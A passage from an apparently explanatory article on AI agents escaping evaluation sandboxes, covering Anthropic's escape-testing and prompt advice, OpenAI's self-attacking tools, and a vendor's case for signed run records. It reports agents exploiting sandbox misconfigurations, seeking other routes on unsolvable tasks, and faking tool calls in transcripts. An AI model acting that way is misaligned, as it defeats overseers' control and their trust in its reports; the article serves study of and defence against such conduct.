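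To find faults like these, someone has to attack the approved configuration before anyone relies on it. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because models that cannot finish a task tend to look for other ways to complete it. This tendency was also a factor at OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its hacking test, but those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

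OpenAI similarly concludes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." It is building tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research environment. Several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks can together open a gap, which a test of the whole environment may find even if reviews of the individual changes miss it. But a failed attack shows only that the attacking model found no way out, and the next model may find one.

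Once a configuration has passed an escape test, attestation can show that later runs use the same configuration. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. Its review of its own sandboxes also found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Departures from the intended configuration therefore seem common enough to justify checking for them.

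Anthropic has also changed its advice on prompts. It recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the statement that the model has no access becomes false, and a model that relies on it may treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instruction would still apply, although the model may not follow it.

### OPAQUE's argument

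OPAQUE, which developed the TRACE standard for signed records of agent runs, argues that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for attested runtime evidence. The company sells products that produce such evidence, so it gains if customers agree, but its argument is still worth checking against what happened.

If each of OpenAI's agents had produced a TRACE record, most of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages would have had valid records, with the right model and policy, because that policy let them use the package service. A relying party that required a valid record would have let them continue. The agents' records would not have shown the changes to the package service in late June unless OpenAI had attested the service separately.

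Signed records might have helped more in the investigation afterwards. Wijk and colleagues went back to OpenAI twice after their first visit, the second time to get a more complete set of transcripts, but their data was still missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had registered every agent at launch and kept a signed record of each run, the investigators could have counted the runs they had not received. They could also have confirmed that nobody had edited the transcripts they did receive, which matters when the company under investigation supplies the data.

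The contents of those transcripts are harder to verify, because agents had faked some of the tool calls in them. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the investigators may have examined different records. Either way, a hash can show that a transcript hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the tool calls in it really happened. Detecting faked calls would require evidence from the machine that runs the commands.

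OPAQUE's argument fits the Anthropic incidents better than the Hugging Face one, because in the Anthropic incidents a single measurable setting was wrong for months without anyone noticing. But a connection test would have found the error without TRACE or any special hardware.
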